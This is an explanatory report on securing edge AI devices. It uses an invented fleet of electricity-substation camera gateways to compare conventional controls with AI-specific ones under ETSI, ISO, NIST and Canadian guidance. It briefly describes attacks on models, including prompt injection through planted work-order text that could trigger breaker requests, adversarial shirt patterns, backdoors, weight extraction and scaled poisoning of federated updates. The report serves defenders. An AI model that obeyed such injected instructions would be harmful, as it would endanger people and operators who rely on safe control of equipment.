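# Security frameworks for AI computing at the edge: combining conventional cybersecurity with AI-specific defences

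## What AI compute security at the edge covers

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device where its data originate, such as a phone, a car, a factory controller or a security camera. Developers usually train the model in a data centre and send a finished copy to the device. The device then performs only inference, applying the trained model to new data to produce a result. Many of these devices still rely on the cloud for updates and monitoring, but they count as edge AI here, as they do for the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Companies choose this arrangement because it produces answers quickly, sends less data over the network and can keep working when the connection drops.

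AI compute security means protecting the hardware, software, data and integrity of AI systems where they run. At the edge, it combines the conventional controls that any networked device needs, such as passwords, encryption and patches, with AI-specific controls. The latter address failures peculiar to learned models, such as overlooking a person because of a pattern on their shirt.

### From camera image to decision

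An imaginary electricity company has 2,000 camera gateways at its substations. Each gateway is a small computer with a camera, used to spot people inside the fence and alert the control room. The camera's sensor turns light into raw image data. An operating system, often a version of Linux, runs the programs and controls which files each one can open. The model is a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training. An accelerator, a chip or part of a chip for model arithmetic, does most of the calculation. An update service fetches new software and weights from the company's servers.

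Suppose someone climbs the fence. A signal processor turns the raw image into an input tensor, a block of numbers in the size and order the model requires. The accelerator combines those numbers with the weights, layer by layer, to produce an output tensor, which lists possible objects with a position and a confidence score for each. Ordinary software then discards objects that score below a threshold. Because the raw output is noisy, the software may also smooth it over time, as Raspberry Pi's *AI Camera* software does. Finally, a rule such as "person inside the fence at night" triggers the alert.

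An attacker can interfere anywhere along this path. For example, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.99 makes the gateway ignore nearly everything the model detects, without any change to the model itself. The path also differs between products. element14 Community, an electronics forum, describes a traditional design in which the camera sends images to the main board, which runs the model or passes the work to a separate accelerator. In a newer design, the accelerator is inside the camera module and sends its output tensor to the board. Securing only the main board of the newer design leaves the chip that runs the model unprotected.

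Small devices have little memory, so developers compress models before shipping them. One common method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. Five million weights take up 20 megabytes at 32 bits each and 5 megabytes at 8 bits. Quantisation can make a model less accurate. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 papers, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) warn that compression can also make a model more susceptible to manipulated inputs. Security tests should therefore use the compressed copy that the devices will run.

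### Basic security terms

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, according to the *Digital Fingerprint* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. To make a digital signature, the publisher of a file processes its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. A signature does not hide the contents, according to NIST's *digital signature* entry, so a thief can still read and copy a signed but unencrypted weights file.

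A root of trust is the hardware and fixed code that every later check on a device relies on. NIST's *roots of trust* entry requires these components to be secure by design, because the rest of the system trusts them without proof. Attestation is signed evidence from a device about the hardware and software it is running, which a remote server can compare with an approved list. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the main operating system cannot read or alter. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on one TEE for servers, stresses that attestation proves what code a machine loaded but not whether that code is correct.

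### Two meanings of "edge device"

Network engineers use "edge device" in a different sense. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, applies the term to equipment on the boundary of an organisation's network that can be reached from the internet, such as routers, firewalls, load balancers and the gateways through which staff connect from home. This equipment need not run any AI. State-backed attackers now often break in through it, especially when the manufacturer no longer issues patches.

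The two meanings overlap. A year earlier, CISA (2025) had also counted Internet of Things devices and internet-facing operational technology (computers that monitor or control physical equipment) as edge devices. A substation gateway with a login page on the public internet is an edge device in both senses, so its operator needs both kinds of guidance. If the operator puts the gateway behind a firewall, the gateway is still edge AI, but the firewall becomes the edge device in the network engineer's sense.

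### The R Street Institute's three layers

The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, was early in applying the term "AI compute security" to edge devices, in two articles and a short overview published in 2024. The first article, *Exploring the Next AI Frontier*, covers AI systems in general and names techniques such as access controls and encryption. The second, *Preparing for the Next AI Frontier*, narrows the definition to measures that "protect the infrastructure, data, and integrity of AI systems within edge devices" and sorts threats and measures into three layers.

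| Layer | Contents | Threats | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge device | Sensors, Internet of Things devices, AI chips in phones and PCs | Physical tampering, data breaches, hijacking by malware | Strong passwords, patches, role-based access control, safety filters, virtual machines, attestation |
| Network | 5G, Wi-Fi and Ethernet links to local servers and the cloud | Interception, alteration of messages in transit, floods of traffic | Encryption, intrusion detection and prevention, anomaly detection, central control of traffic, network segmentation |
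| AI compute | Edge servers, models, inference engines, AI applications | Unauthorised access, poisoned training data, manipulated inputs | Authentication of users and devices, validation of training data, adversarial training, models that take context into account |

Adversarial training means training a model on manipulated examples as well as normal ones, so it learns to resist them. As the table shows, the main merit of the account is that it puts conventional and AI-specific measures side by side. The layers overlap, however. R Street places AI chips in the device layer, but its example of unauthorised access in the AI compute layer is a computing node inside a phone. Attacks can also move between layers. For example, a burglar who opens a gateway can copy its network password, log in to the update server and plant altered weights.

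R Street Institute's overview, *Securing the Future of AI at the Edge*, ends by urging policymakers to fund joint research by government, industry and universities into "comprehensive AI compute security frameworks". The overview itself is a starting point for such a framework. It calls for timely patches but doesn't say whether the chip maker, the model's developer or the operator must supply them. It also seldom specifies how strong a measure has to be. It comes closest when it recommends AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key, but the key's length doesn't help if the device stores the key in an unencrypted file next to the data. Devices also vary in what they can run. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey that judged even TLS, the usual encryption for network connections, too heavy for machine learning on microcontrollers, the smallest class of computer.

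R Street also gives no evidence that the measures work on edge devices. For instance, it calls adversarial training effective without showing that it works on them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that 6 of 17 papers on attacks against on-device AI used manipulated inputs, while none of 44 papers on defences dealt with them. Of those 44, 27 dealt with theft of models and other intellectual property. Their search covered only work on on-device inference, so it left out the large general literature on robust models. Still, there is little published evidence that those general results hold when models are compressed and run on small hardware, so anyone who builds such a device will have to test this.

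### Why cloud security does not carry over

In a data centre, guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the machines. Even TEEs, which cloud providers offer so that customers need not trust the provider's software, depend on this physical security. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's server TEE is designed to protect against hostile provider software, but on the assumption that whoever houses the machine will not attack the hardware. In 2025 researchers extracted secrets from the TEE by placing a small circuit between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two of these attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), attacks of this type cost less than $1,000. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, because physical attacks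 were outside the product's scope. Intel (2025) took the same position on its own products.

That position is defensible for a cloud provider, which controls its buildings and has a reputation to lose. A gateway on a pole has no comparable protector. In other cases the owner is the attacker, since a customer may want to copy the model in a phone or unlock a driving feature without paying. Many small devices have no removable memory modules, so the two attacks described above may not work on them without changes, but their hosts still can't be assumed trustworthy. Some edge designs make that assumption anyway. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) treats invasive physical attacks as out of scope, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a chip's power use, and fault injection, which disturbs a chip to cause errors an attacker can exploit. Buyers should check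 which attacks a design excludes before considering its features.

An attacker who captures one device can also endanger the rest. If all 2,000 gateways run the same weights, an attacker who extracts them from one can search without time pressure for images that fool the other 1,999. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) argue in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory paper *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that defenders should expect some extraction and limit its value to the attacker.

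Another difference is that a cloud operator can usually isolate a suspect server at once, whereas a gateway with a broken radio link cannot prove its state to anyone or receive an order to stop. Making such a device shut itself down is not always safe. Oesch and colleagues point out that quarantining a healthy drone or interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what a disconnected device may keep doing.

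Patching is slow for much the same reasons. When a cloud provider patches its own machines, every customer gets the fix, but the electricity company has to reach 2,000 boxes. If 5 per cent are offline on the day of an urgent patch, 100 stay vulnerable, perhaps until a technician drives out.

### Privacy and resilience in practice

R Street counts privacy and resilience among the benefits of secure computing at the edge. As it argues, sending less data over long distances leaves less for an outsider to intercept, but privacy also depends on who can log in to the device. In March 2021 a hacker gained access to more than 150,000 live cameras belonging to customers of Verkada, a Californian company, even though the cameras, according to Oesch and colleagues, ran AI on the device. The US Department of Justice later filed a complaint on a referral from the FTC, the consumer protection agency, alleging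 that Verkada had failed to require unique and complex passwords, encrypt customer data adequately and secure its network. The complaint also alleged that a hacker had been able to watch patients in psychiatric hospitals.

A device with its own model can keep working when the network fails, but only functions that run from sensor to action without the cloud are resilient in R Street's sense. When Amazon's cloud service broke down in October 2025, users reported that their Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reported that owners of one brand of smart bed were stuck in a sitting position or had the heating on full. These devices were in people's homes but depended on servers elsewhere. A substation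 gateway that loses its link can still detect an intruder, but it can't alert anyone without a second route, such as an on-site siren. During an attack, continued operation is also weak evidence that a device is secure, since it may be running the attacker's model.

### What a complete framework must contain

A framework needs six parts before anyone can implement or evaluate it. The table shows them for one risk to the substation gateways.

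| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What needs protection? | The weights of the model that detects people |
| Threats | Who could harm it, and how? | A thief takes a gateway and copies its storage |
| Controls | What stands in the way? | Encryption of the weights, with the key inside the processor |
| Owner of each control | Who answers for it? | The gateway maker's head of product security |
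| Evidence | How does anyone know that it works? | A laboratory's report on ten days of attempts to extract the weights from a production gateway |
| Response | What happens when it fails? | The company revokes the gateway's credentials, assumes that the thief has the weights and starts work on a replacement model |

The example specifies ten days because a laboratory cannot test a claim as general as "the weights are secure." Oesch and colleagues want every security claim to state the attacker's budget: how many queries or measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices.

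They also warn against relying on one control to meet several goals. Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop an image from fooling it, and a valid signature does not rule out a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. Each threat on the list therefore needs its own defence. Each control also needs a named owner, because a gateway may combine a chip, a model and software from three different firms, and a patch can wait for months while each firm expects the others to act. The response to a theft needs planning in advance. Revocation can block a stolen gateway from receiving future updates and keys, but it cannot retrieve weights that the thief has already copied.

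## Listing the systems and ranking the threats

Building a framework starts with an inventory, because nobody can assign controls to a system that is missing from the list. In July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued ITSP.80.101, a set of guidelines for organisations that develop, deploy or operate edge AI. It extends *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*, the Centre's general primer, and keeps the primer's three pillars:

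- Protecting against adversarial use of AI, which mostly means monitoring devices so that the operator can detect and contain attacks.
- Protecting AI systems, from the inventory and supply chain to the disposal of old devices.
- Protecting users and business processes through privacy controls, human oversight and fallbacks that work without the AI.

### What goes into the inventory

The Centre wants the search to cover every form of AI, including simple if/then rules and features a buyer may not notice. For each system, the operator records what it does, what could happen if it fails, whether it affects physical equipment and whether people can take over. The operator also records how much the system depends on the cloud and lists its components, including firmware, models, datasets and configuration files. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational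 Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, adds to this list any component that relies on the AI. For the substation gateways, that includes the control-room software that displays their alerts.

The operator then assigns each system to one of three risk tiers: safety-critical, business-critical or operational. ITSP.80.101 gives no criteria for them, so each organisation needs its own rule. A simple rule is that a system is safety-critical if a wrong output could injure someone or operate dangerous equipment, business-critical if it could interrupt an important service, and operational otherwise. The tier depends on what the system does, so it can change even when the hardware stays the same. A camera that only sends alerts might be business-critical, but it becomes safety-critical once it can influence a high-voltage switch. The Centre therefore ties the inventory to change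 management, so that a new AI function triggers a review.

ITSP.80.101 also describes eight categories of edge AI, each with typical weaknesses.

| Category | Example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A. Rule-based systems | Safety interlock | An attacker raises a pressure alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 psi |
| B. Search, planning and optimisation | Route planning | False map data sends a vehicle along an unsafe route |
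| C. Probabilistic reasoning | Combining uncertain sensor readings | Slightly biased inputs gradually shift the estimate without setting off an alarm |
| D. Classic machine learning | Decision trees | An attacker steals or alters the model file |
| E. Computer vision pipelines | Interpreting video | A pattern placed in view misleads the system |
| F. Deep learning (non-generative) | Voice recognition | Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, and flaws in the machine-learning software |
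| G. Generative AI and small language models | Interpreting complex commands | Prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text in its input as an instruction |
| H. Reinforcement learning and autonomy | Drones and robots | Physical tampering, manipulated inputs and altered models, with immediate physical effects |

One device can belong to several categories. The list is most useful for helping people look beyond the neural network, because category A also includes settings such as the gateways' detection threshold.

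### The example fleet

The electricity company, its 2,000 camera gateways and all figures about them are invented. Each gateway stands at an unstaffed substation and runs two models. An 8-bit vision model detects people. A small language model, a compact version of the kind behind chatbots, combines those detections with work orders and messages from maintenance crews, then writes a report for the control room. If someone seems to be in danger near live equipment, the language model can also send a request to open a breaker, a switch that cuts the current. Many gateways use mobile connections that drop out for hours.

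The fleet falls into categories A, E, F and G, and also into H if a breaker can open without a person's approval. Its tier is safety-critical.

This design is deliberately contentious. CISA typically places language models in business networks, far from field equipment, and advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. A cautious company might therefore remove the breaker function, which would eliminate several threats without buying security hardware. If the company keeps the function, the design has to allow for errors by the language model.

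The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests testing its guidelines on one representative or high-impact device by answering four questions. The answers for a gateway are below.

*What decisions does the device make autonomously?* It decides whether an image contains a person, whether to send an alert and whether to request that a breaker be opened. It does not operate the breaker itself.

*What inputs influence those decisions?* The camera image, the work orders and the crews' messages are the obvious ones, but the detection threshold, the alert rules and the clock matter too. If the rule is "person inside the fence at night", an attacker can suppress the alert by setting the clock to noon, without attacking either model.

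*What happens if the device fails or is compromised?* A failed gateway misses intruders and people in danger. A compromised one can also send false breaker requests, report an intruder when the site is empty, or give an attacker a route to the substation's other equipment.

*What fallback exists?* The control room has a separate connection for operating breakers, and protection relays cut the current when they detect an electrical fault. Neither can detect a person, so the only substitute during a network failure is an on-site siren. The company also has to check that the fallback is independent, because in the Polish attack described below, the attacker disabled protection relays at two sites as well as the controllers.

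The Centre uses the answers to set priorities. Weak or unchecked inputs call for better detection, integrity controls and monitoring, while severe consequences with a poor fallback call for safety mechanisms, network segmentation and human override. The gateway needs both sets of measures.

### Five attacker positions

ITSP.80.101 describes weaknesses but does not sort attackers by what they can reach. Oesch and colleagues sort them into four profiles: those who can choose inputs and observe outputs, those who control software on the device, those who have captured the device, and those with a laboratory for opening its chips. The paper treats supply-chain compromise and stolen signing keys as separate scenarios. For a whole fleet, five attacker positions are more convenient because they also cover the company's suppliers and staff.

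A **remote network attacker** can reach login pages, maintenance connections and the update server, and usually wants to stop the device or use it as a way in. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes an attack that did both at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. The attacker entered the farms' substations through internet-facing firewalls that accepted logins without a second factor, then used default passwords to damage controllers. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them.

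On the same day, the attacker stopped a steam turbine at a heat and power plant serving about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attacker got in through an industrial controller that had a mobile modem and a default password. The attacker reached the controller from a wind farm through a grid operator's private mobile network, which allowed any connected device to contact any other. Staff restored the plant before customers lost heat or power. A camera gateway with a mobile modem could give an attacker the same access, and this attacker scanned the plant's network for video surveillance services.

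**An attacker who can only shape inputs** stands in front of the camera or gets text into a work order, usually to mislead a model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list an attack on phone apps that succeeded 99.12 per cent of the time with 77 queries. That many queries are easy to make on a phone the attacker owns, but at a substation each failed attempt may raise an alarm, so the attacker would do better to practise on a stolen copy of the model.

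**A supply-chain attacker** works for, or has broken into, a company that provides the chip, software, training data or model. The attacker usually aims to change the product before delivery, because one change can then reach all 2,000 gateways.

**Physical access.** A thief can read a gateway's storage, connect to its debugging port and take measurements while it runs, usually to steal the model. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) assumes an attacker who feeds chosen inputs to an edge accelerator and records its power use or electromagnetic emissions to recover the weights, without knowing the chip's internal design. Attackers can sometimes steal a model without the device. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) assumes that attackers extract models from the installation files of phone apps with off-the-shelf tools. If the gateway's maker puts unencrypted updates on a public website,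 anyone can try to extract the model from them in the same way.

**Insider.** An employee or contractor may already have access to the training data, the update server or the signing keys. Insiders usually aim to steal or change the model. An outsider can get the same access with a stolen account. At the Polish heat plant, CERT Polska found failed firewall logins under a username linked to a contractor that installs remote-control systems.

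The positions are not in order of increasing skill. Oesch and colleagues note that software alone can trigger some attacks that disturb a chip's operation, so a remote attacker may not need physical access. An attacker who holds a device does not automatically control its TEE.

### Which kind of control each threat needs

The table applies the five positions to the fleet's main assets. "Conventional" means conventional controls are enough if the company implements them well. "Both" means conventional controls help but leave a gap that needs an AI-specific control.

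| Attacker position | Model weights | Detection of people | Breaker requests | Continued operation | Substation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Conventional | Conventional | Conventional | Conventional | Conventional |
| Inputs only | Both | AI-specific | Both | Conventional | Conventional |
| Supply chain | Conventional | Both | Both | Conventional | Conventional |
| Holding the device | Both | Both | Both | Conventional | Conventional |
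| Insider | Conventional | Both | Both | Conventional | Conventional |

Conventional controls are enough in 15 of the 25 cells, including every cell for the remote attacker. Someone who logs in with a default password can replace the model or forge a breaker request, but a strong login and signed files defend against that, and setting them up requires no knowledge of machine learning.

By contrast, a person wearing a shirt patterned to fool the vision model breaks no access rule, so the company has to train and test the model against such patterns. If an attacker plants an instruction in a work order to trigger breaker requests, the company needs both conventional and AI-specific controls. Training may make the language model less likely to obey the instruction, and a fixed cap on requests limits the damage when it does obey. Supply-chain attackers and insiders also require both kinds of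 control, because a model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor.

### Ranking the three worst outcomes

Ranking threats by consequence requires estimating how many sites an attack can affect at once, how long recovery takes and whether people could be hurt. For example, the estimates might assume that each breaker in the fleet supplies 1,500 customers.

1. An attacker uses gateways to enter the control networks of 30 substations, opens the breakers and destroys the controllers. Crews have to visit every site, so 45,000 customers lose power for 24 hours, a total of 1,080,000 customer-hours.
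2. A malicious update makes 200 gateways send false breaker requests, and the substations carry them out. This affects 300,000 customers, but the control room still works and restores power in two hours, for a total of 600,000 customer-hours.
3. The vision model misses a person near live equipment. The result may be a death, which customer-hours cannot measure. It ranks third because fences, locks and safe-working rules still offer protection, and because an attacker has to send someone to each site.

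The order depends on the assumptions. If the outage in the second case lasted more than 3.6 hours, it would become the larger of the two. If maintenance crews relied on the cameras for their safety, the third outcome should move to the top. Scale also matters. In Poland, even losing generation at all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid, according to CERT Polska.

Theft of the weights is not on the list. It would cost the company money, but it would affect safety mainly by making the third outcome easier to cause. Conventional controls can prevent the worst outcome, which should influence how the company spends its first year's security budget.

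### Common errors

A list of only the systems that the organisation bought as AI can miss models built into other equipment. CISA says some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, such as models that predict changes in grid frequency, and may need an internet connection to work. The electricity company could list all 2,000 cameras and still miss a model inside a controller. CISA advises buyers to negotiate contracts that disclose AI features, show where the models are hosted and let the operator switch those features off. A standard list of software components may not be enough, because its minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software, so the buyer should ask about models and training data separately.

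Ranking threats by novelty is another error. Of the 17 attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, only one was about stopping a device from working, while the attacks in Poland were purely destructive. The Polish attacks did not target AI, so they cannot show how often models are attacked in the field, but they show that attackers already exploit default passwords and exposed firewalls at substations. Adding a model to a gateway does not remove those weaknesses. CISA recommends modelling threats with two catalogues from MITRE, a US non-profit organisation: ATT&CK for conventional attacks and ATLAS for attacks on AI.

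The last mistake is to assume that a device is physically safe because it stands behind a fence. CERT Polska says the attacked substations were of a type that is typically unstaffed, so a thief may have hours before anyone arrives. Gateways also routinely leave the site. If the company replaces 4 per cent of them each year, 80 devices a year pass through vans, repair shops and recycling firms, each possibly with a copy of the weights and a working password. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants operators to wipe retired devices, verify the result and revoke their credentials. It also wants them to be able to do this remotely for lost or stolen devices, although a remote command has no effect on a gateway that a thief keeps switched off.

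## Choosing the standards to build on

Once the electricity company has ranked the threats, it still has to decide which controls to install, how strong they must be and how to prove to others that they work. Standards bodies have already answered many of these questions, and adopting their answers takes less work than starting from nothing. The company has to combine several standards, however, because none of the main candidates covers a substation gateway all the way from its chip to its language model.

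### Four kinds of document

People use "standard" for documents that serve four different purposes. The example of a single measure, encrypting the weights stored on each gateway, shows how they differ.

A management system standard sets rules for running an organisation's security. The best known is ISO/IEC 27001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It requires a company to assess its risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct what the audits find. The electricity company would have to decide whether theft of the weights is a risk worth treating and record its reasons. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same method to AI and also covers effects on people and society.

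An outcome framework lists the results to achieve without prescribing how to achieve them. One result in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is that stored data stay confidential, intact and available. The framework groups its results into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A company can compare its current state with its target for each result, which makes the framework useful for reporting to a board.

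A control catalogue is more specific. Control SC-28 in NIST's SP 800-53 requires an organisation to protect stored information, but leaves blanks for details such as which information to protect. The company would fill in "model weights". The companion SP 800-53B defines low, moderate and high baselines, which are standard sets of controls based on how much harm a system's failure would do.

The last kind of document covers AI security, meaning the security of the model itself. Some of these documents contain requirements that a product can fail, while others only give advice.

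Independent firms can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001. The security company Bright Defense, in *ISO 27001* (2026), cites an ISO survey that counted 96,709 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for 2024. Certification against ISO/IEC 27001 still uses the 2022 edition with a 2024 amendment. ISO (2026) published a new edition of ISO/IEC 27000 in July, but it is only the overview of the family and does not require organisations to recertify.

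A certificate covers how an organisation works within a stated scope, not its products. A gateway maker could hold a valid certificate for its head office and still ship devices with unencrypted model weights. Buyers should therefore read the scope before relying on the certificate.

NIST issues no certificates for its framework or its catalogue, but assessors can audit a system against the SP 800-53 controls, and US agencies use the results to decide whether a system may operate. Organisations can also combine the different kinds of standard. In February, ISO (2026) published ISO/IEC TS 27103, which gives guidance on using its standards inside an outcome framework.

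### ETSI's baseline for AI systems

EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, is the most concrete of the AI documents. ETSI, a European standards body, first published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard that December. Adoption did not make it law, but national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards.

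ETSI groups 13 principles under five phases of an AI system's life. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a developer can ignore a recommendation and still claim to conform. The table counts a provision that contains both words as a requirement.

| Phase | Principles | Main subjects | Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
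| Secure design | 4 | Training, threat analysis, human oversight | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5 | Inventory, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 1 | Information and support for users | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 2 | Updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 1 | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

Maintenance is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements, which is awkward for a gateway that may stay in the field for ten years.

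Most provisions specify who has to act. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions for its data and keep the data intact. ETSI also defines end-users and "affected entities", whom the others have to inform or support. One organisation can have several roles. The electricity company is an operator, but if it retrains the vision model on its own footage, it also takes on the duties of a developer.

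These roles settle who has to supply patches, which R Street left open. Developers "shall provide security updates and patches, where possible" and notify the operators, who deliver them to users. If a developer can't supply an update, it needs a contingency plan.

Another ETSI provision that applies to the gateways requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality". The language model may therefore send breaker requests, if the company keeps that function, but it should not have permission to change the detection threshold.

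The requirement for model files is that "Developers shall release cryptographic hashes" so that recipients can check what they received. Comparing hashes reveals a damaged or altered download, but an attacker who controls the download site can replace both the file and its hash. The company should therefore insist that the developer also sign the hash.

ETSI requires developers to apply "proportionate protections" when model weights could be confidential, but it does not define "proportionate". One developer may take it to mean a key locked inside the processor, while another may take it to mean a password on a shared folder, so the buyer has to specify which it expects.

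ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. The electricity company could therefore collect logs from all 2,000 gateways without analysing them and still meet the requirement. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, retesting after a major model update. A buyer can address these weaknesses by making the recommendations that matter to it mandatory in the contract.

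A companion specification, ETSI TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms to the provisions. A separate report, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to implement them.

### What EN 304 223 omits at the edge

EN 304 223 has no provision on secure boot, in which a device checks the signature on each piece of software before running it at start-up, and it does not mention attestation or physical tampering. These omissions are understandable in a standard meant for every kind of AI system, but they matter a great deal for an edge device mounted on a pole.

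A careful developer might still choose the right controls, because ETSI requires developers and operators to analyse the threats to their systems, and theft is an obvious threat to a gateway. But the provisions give assessors no specific check for an open debugging port or a key stored next to the data it encrypts. Two gateways could therefore receive equally good reports even if a thief could copy the model from one of them in ten minutes.

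Some provisions also lose their effect once the attacker has the hardware. ETSI suggests limiting how often customers can query a model through an API, to make the model harder to reconstruct, but someone with a stolen gateway can bypass the API and read the storage. The requirement to securely delete data and configuration details when a system is retired depends on the owner still having the device.

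Edge developers can use EN 304 223 for the model, its data and its suppliers, but they need a device standard for the hardware that runs the model. The Canadian guidelines, ITSP.80.101, help link the two, although they are advisory and lack testable requirements.

### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090 is newer and less demanding. ISO (2026) published it on 14 October and says it aims to provide information about threats specific to AI systems, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them. It is guidance, so a supplier's claim to be "certified to 27090" is mistaken or misleading.

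According to a summary by the consultancy IsecT, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), the standard covers at least a dozen threats and gives each about a page. They include:

- poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the model
- evasion by means of adversarial examples
- membership inference and model inversion, which reveal information about the training data
- theft of the model
- prompt injection, and output injection, in which the model's output carries an attack to whatever system receives it.

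Annex A maps the attacks to the stages of an AI system's life cycle and to the assets they affect. A team can use it to check the threat table it built from its own inventory for missing entries.

Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. For example, the AI counterpart of a flood of network traffic is an input designed to make a model calculate for as long as possible. Such an input can drain a small battery-powered device without causing unusual traffic, so a network filter may not detect it.

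Annex C deals with federated learning, a method in which each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which merges them. The example gateways don't use it, but it appeals to companies that want to keep their images on site. It also lets an attacker who captures one device influence all the others. If the server averages the changes from 2,000 gateways, each counts for one two-thousandth of the result. An attacker can offset this by multiplying a malicious change by 2,000, unless the server caps the size of the changes it accepts.

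IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely ignoring accidents, bugs, power faults and insiders. The neglect of insiders is the most serious for the gateways, since insiders are one of the fleet's five attacker positions. Power faults also matter at unstaffed sites. A company that used the standard as its only list of threats would largely overlook both.

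Much of the same material is available free from the OWASP AI Exchange, whose *AI Security Overview* introduces more than 300 pages of threats, controls and tests. Over 170 specialists keep these pages up to date under OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The Exchange contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and puts its own text in the public domain. It is more practical and easier to search than the ISO standard, but its contents change continually, so a contract that refers to it should attach a dated copy.

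### NIST's drafts and their new names

NIST is working on two AI documents and renamed both in the autumn of 2026, after an executive order replaced "AI" with "SI" in agencies' vocabulary. The Cyber AI Profile, written for NIST's outcome framework, became the Cyber SI Profile. The Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), written for its control catalogue, became the *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). NIST left earlier documents unaltered, so anyone searching for them needs both sets of names. Contracts should cite a document's number and date.

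A profile of the Cybersecurity Framework shows which of its outcomes to prioritise in a particular setting. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, numbered IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), sets priorities for three areas. "Secure" means protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" means using AI to improve its cybersecurity, and "Thwart" means preparing for attackers who use AI. The gateways fall mainly under Secure. Defend would apply if the company used AI to sort the gateways' alerts, and Thwart would apply if it expected attackers to use AI to find flaws in the gateways' software.

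The draft is written for organisations that already have a cybersecurity programme, and it leaves "AI" undefined so that it can cover everything from expert systems to chatbots. That breadth makes it useful to a security chief who oversees many kinds of AI, but less useful to an engineer who has to decide where a gateway stores its keys.

The next version of NIST's profile may not be much more specific, because participants at a January 2026 workshop told NIST that overly specific guidelines would soon become outdated. They also asked for worked examples, including one on operational technology. The two requests are hard to satisfy in one document, but NIST could keep the profile general and put the examples in an appendix that it revises more often.

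NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and held three working sessions in April and May. In August 2026 it published summaries of its two workshops, Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* and Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the draft's status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft of the profile.

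The overlays are further behind. NIST aimed to publish the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 June, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October, the outline was still the newest document listed on the project page.

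### How NIST makes an overlay

An overlay adapts a standard set of controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* justifies this approach by noting that an AI system's security is closely tied to that of the computers it runs on, and that many organisations already use SP 800-53. Conventional controls alone were enough in 15 of the 25 cells of the example fleet's threat table, which supports the argument.

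NIST builds each overlay in three steps. First, it maps the numbered attack types in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, to controls in SP 800-53. It then assumes that an organisation has implemented the moderate baseline and identifies the controls that should already be in place. Finally, it tailors the controls to a use case by changing a requirement, suggesting a value that a control leaves blank or adding an explanation.

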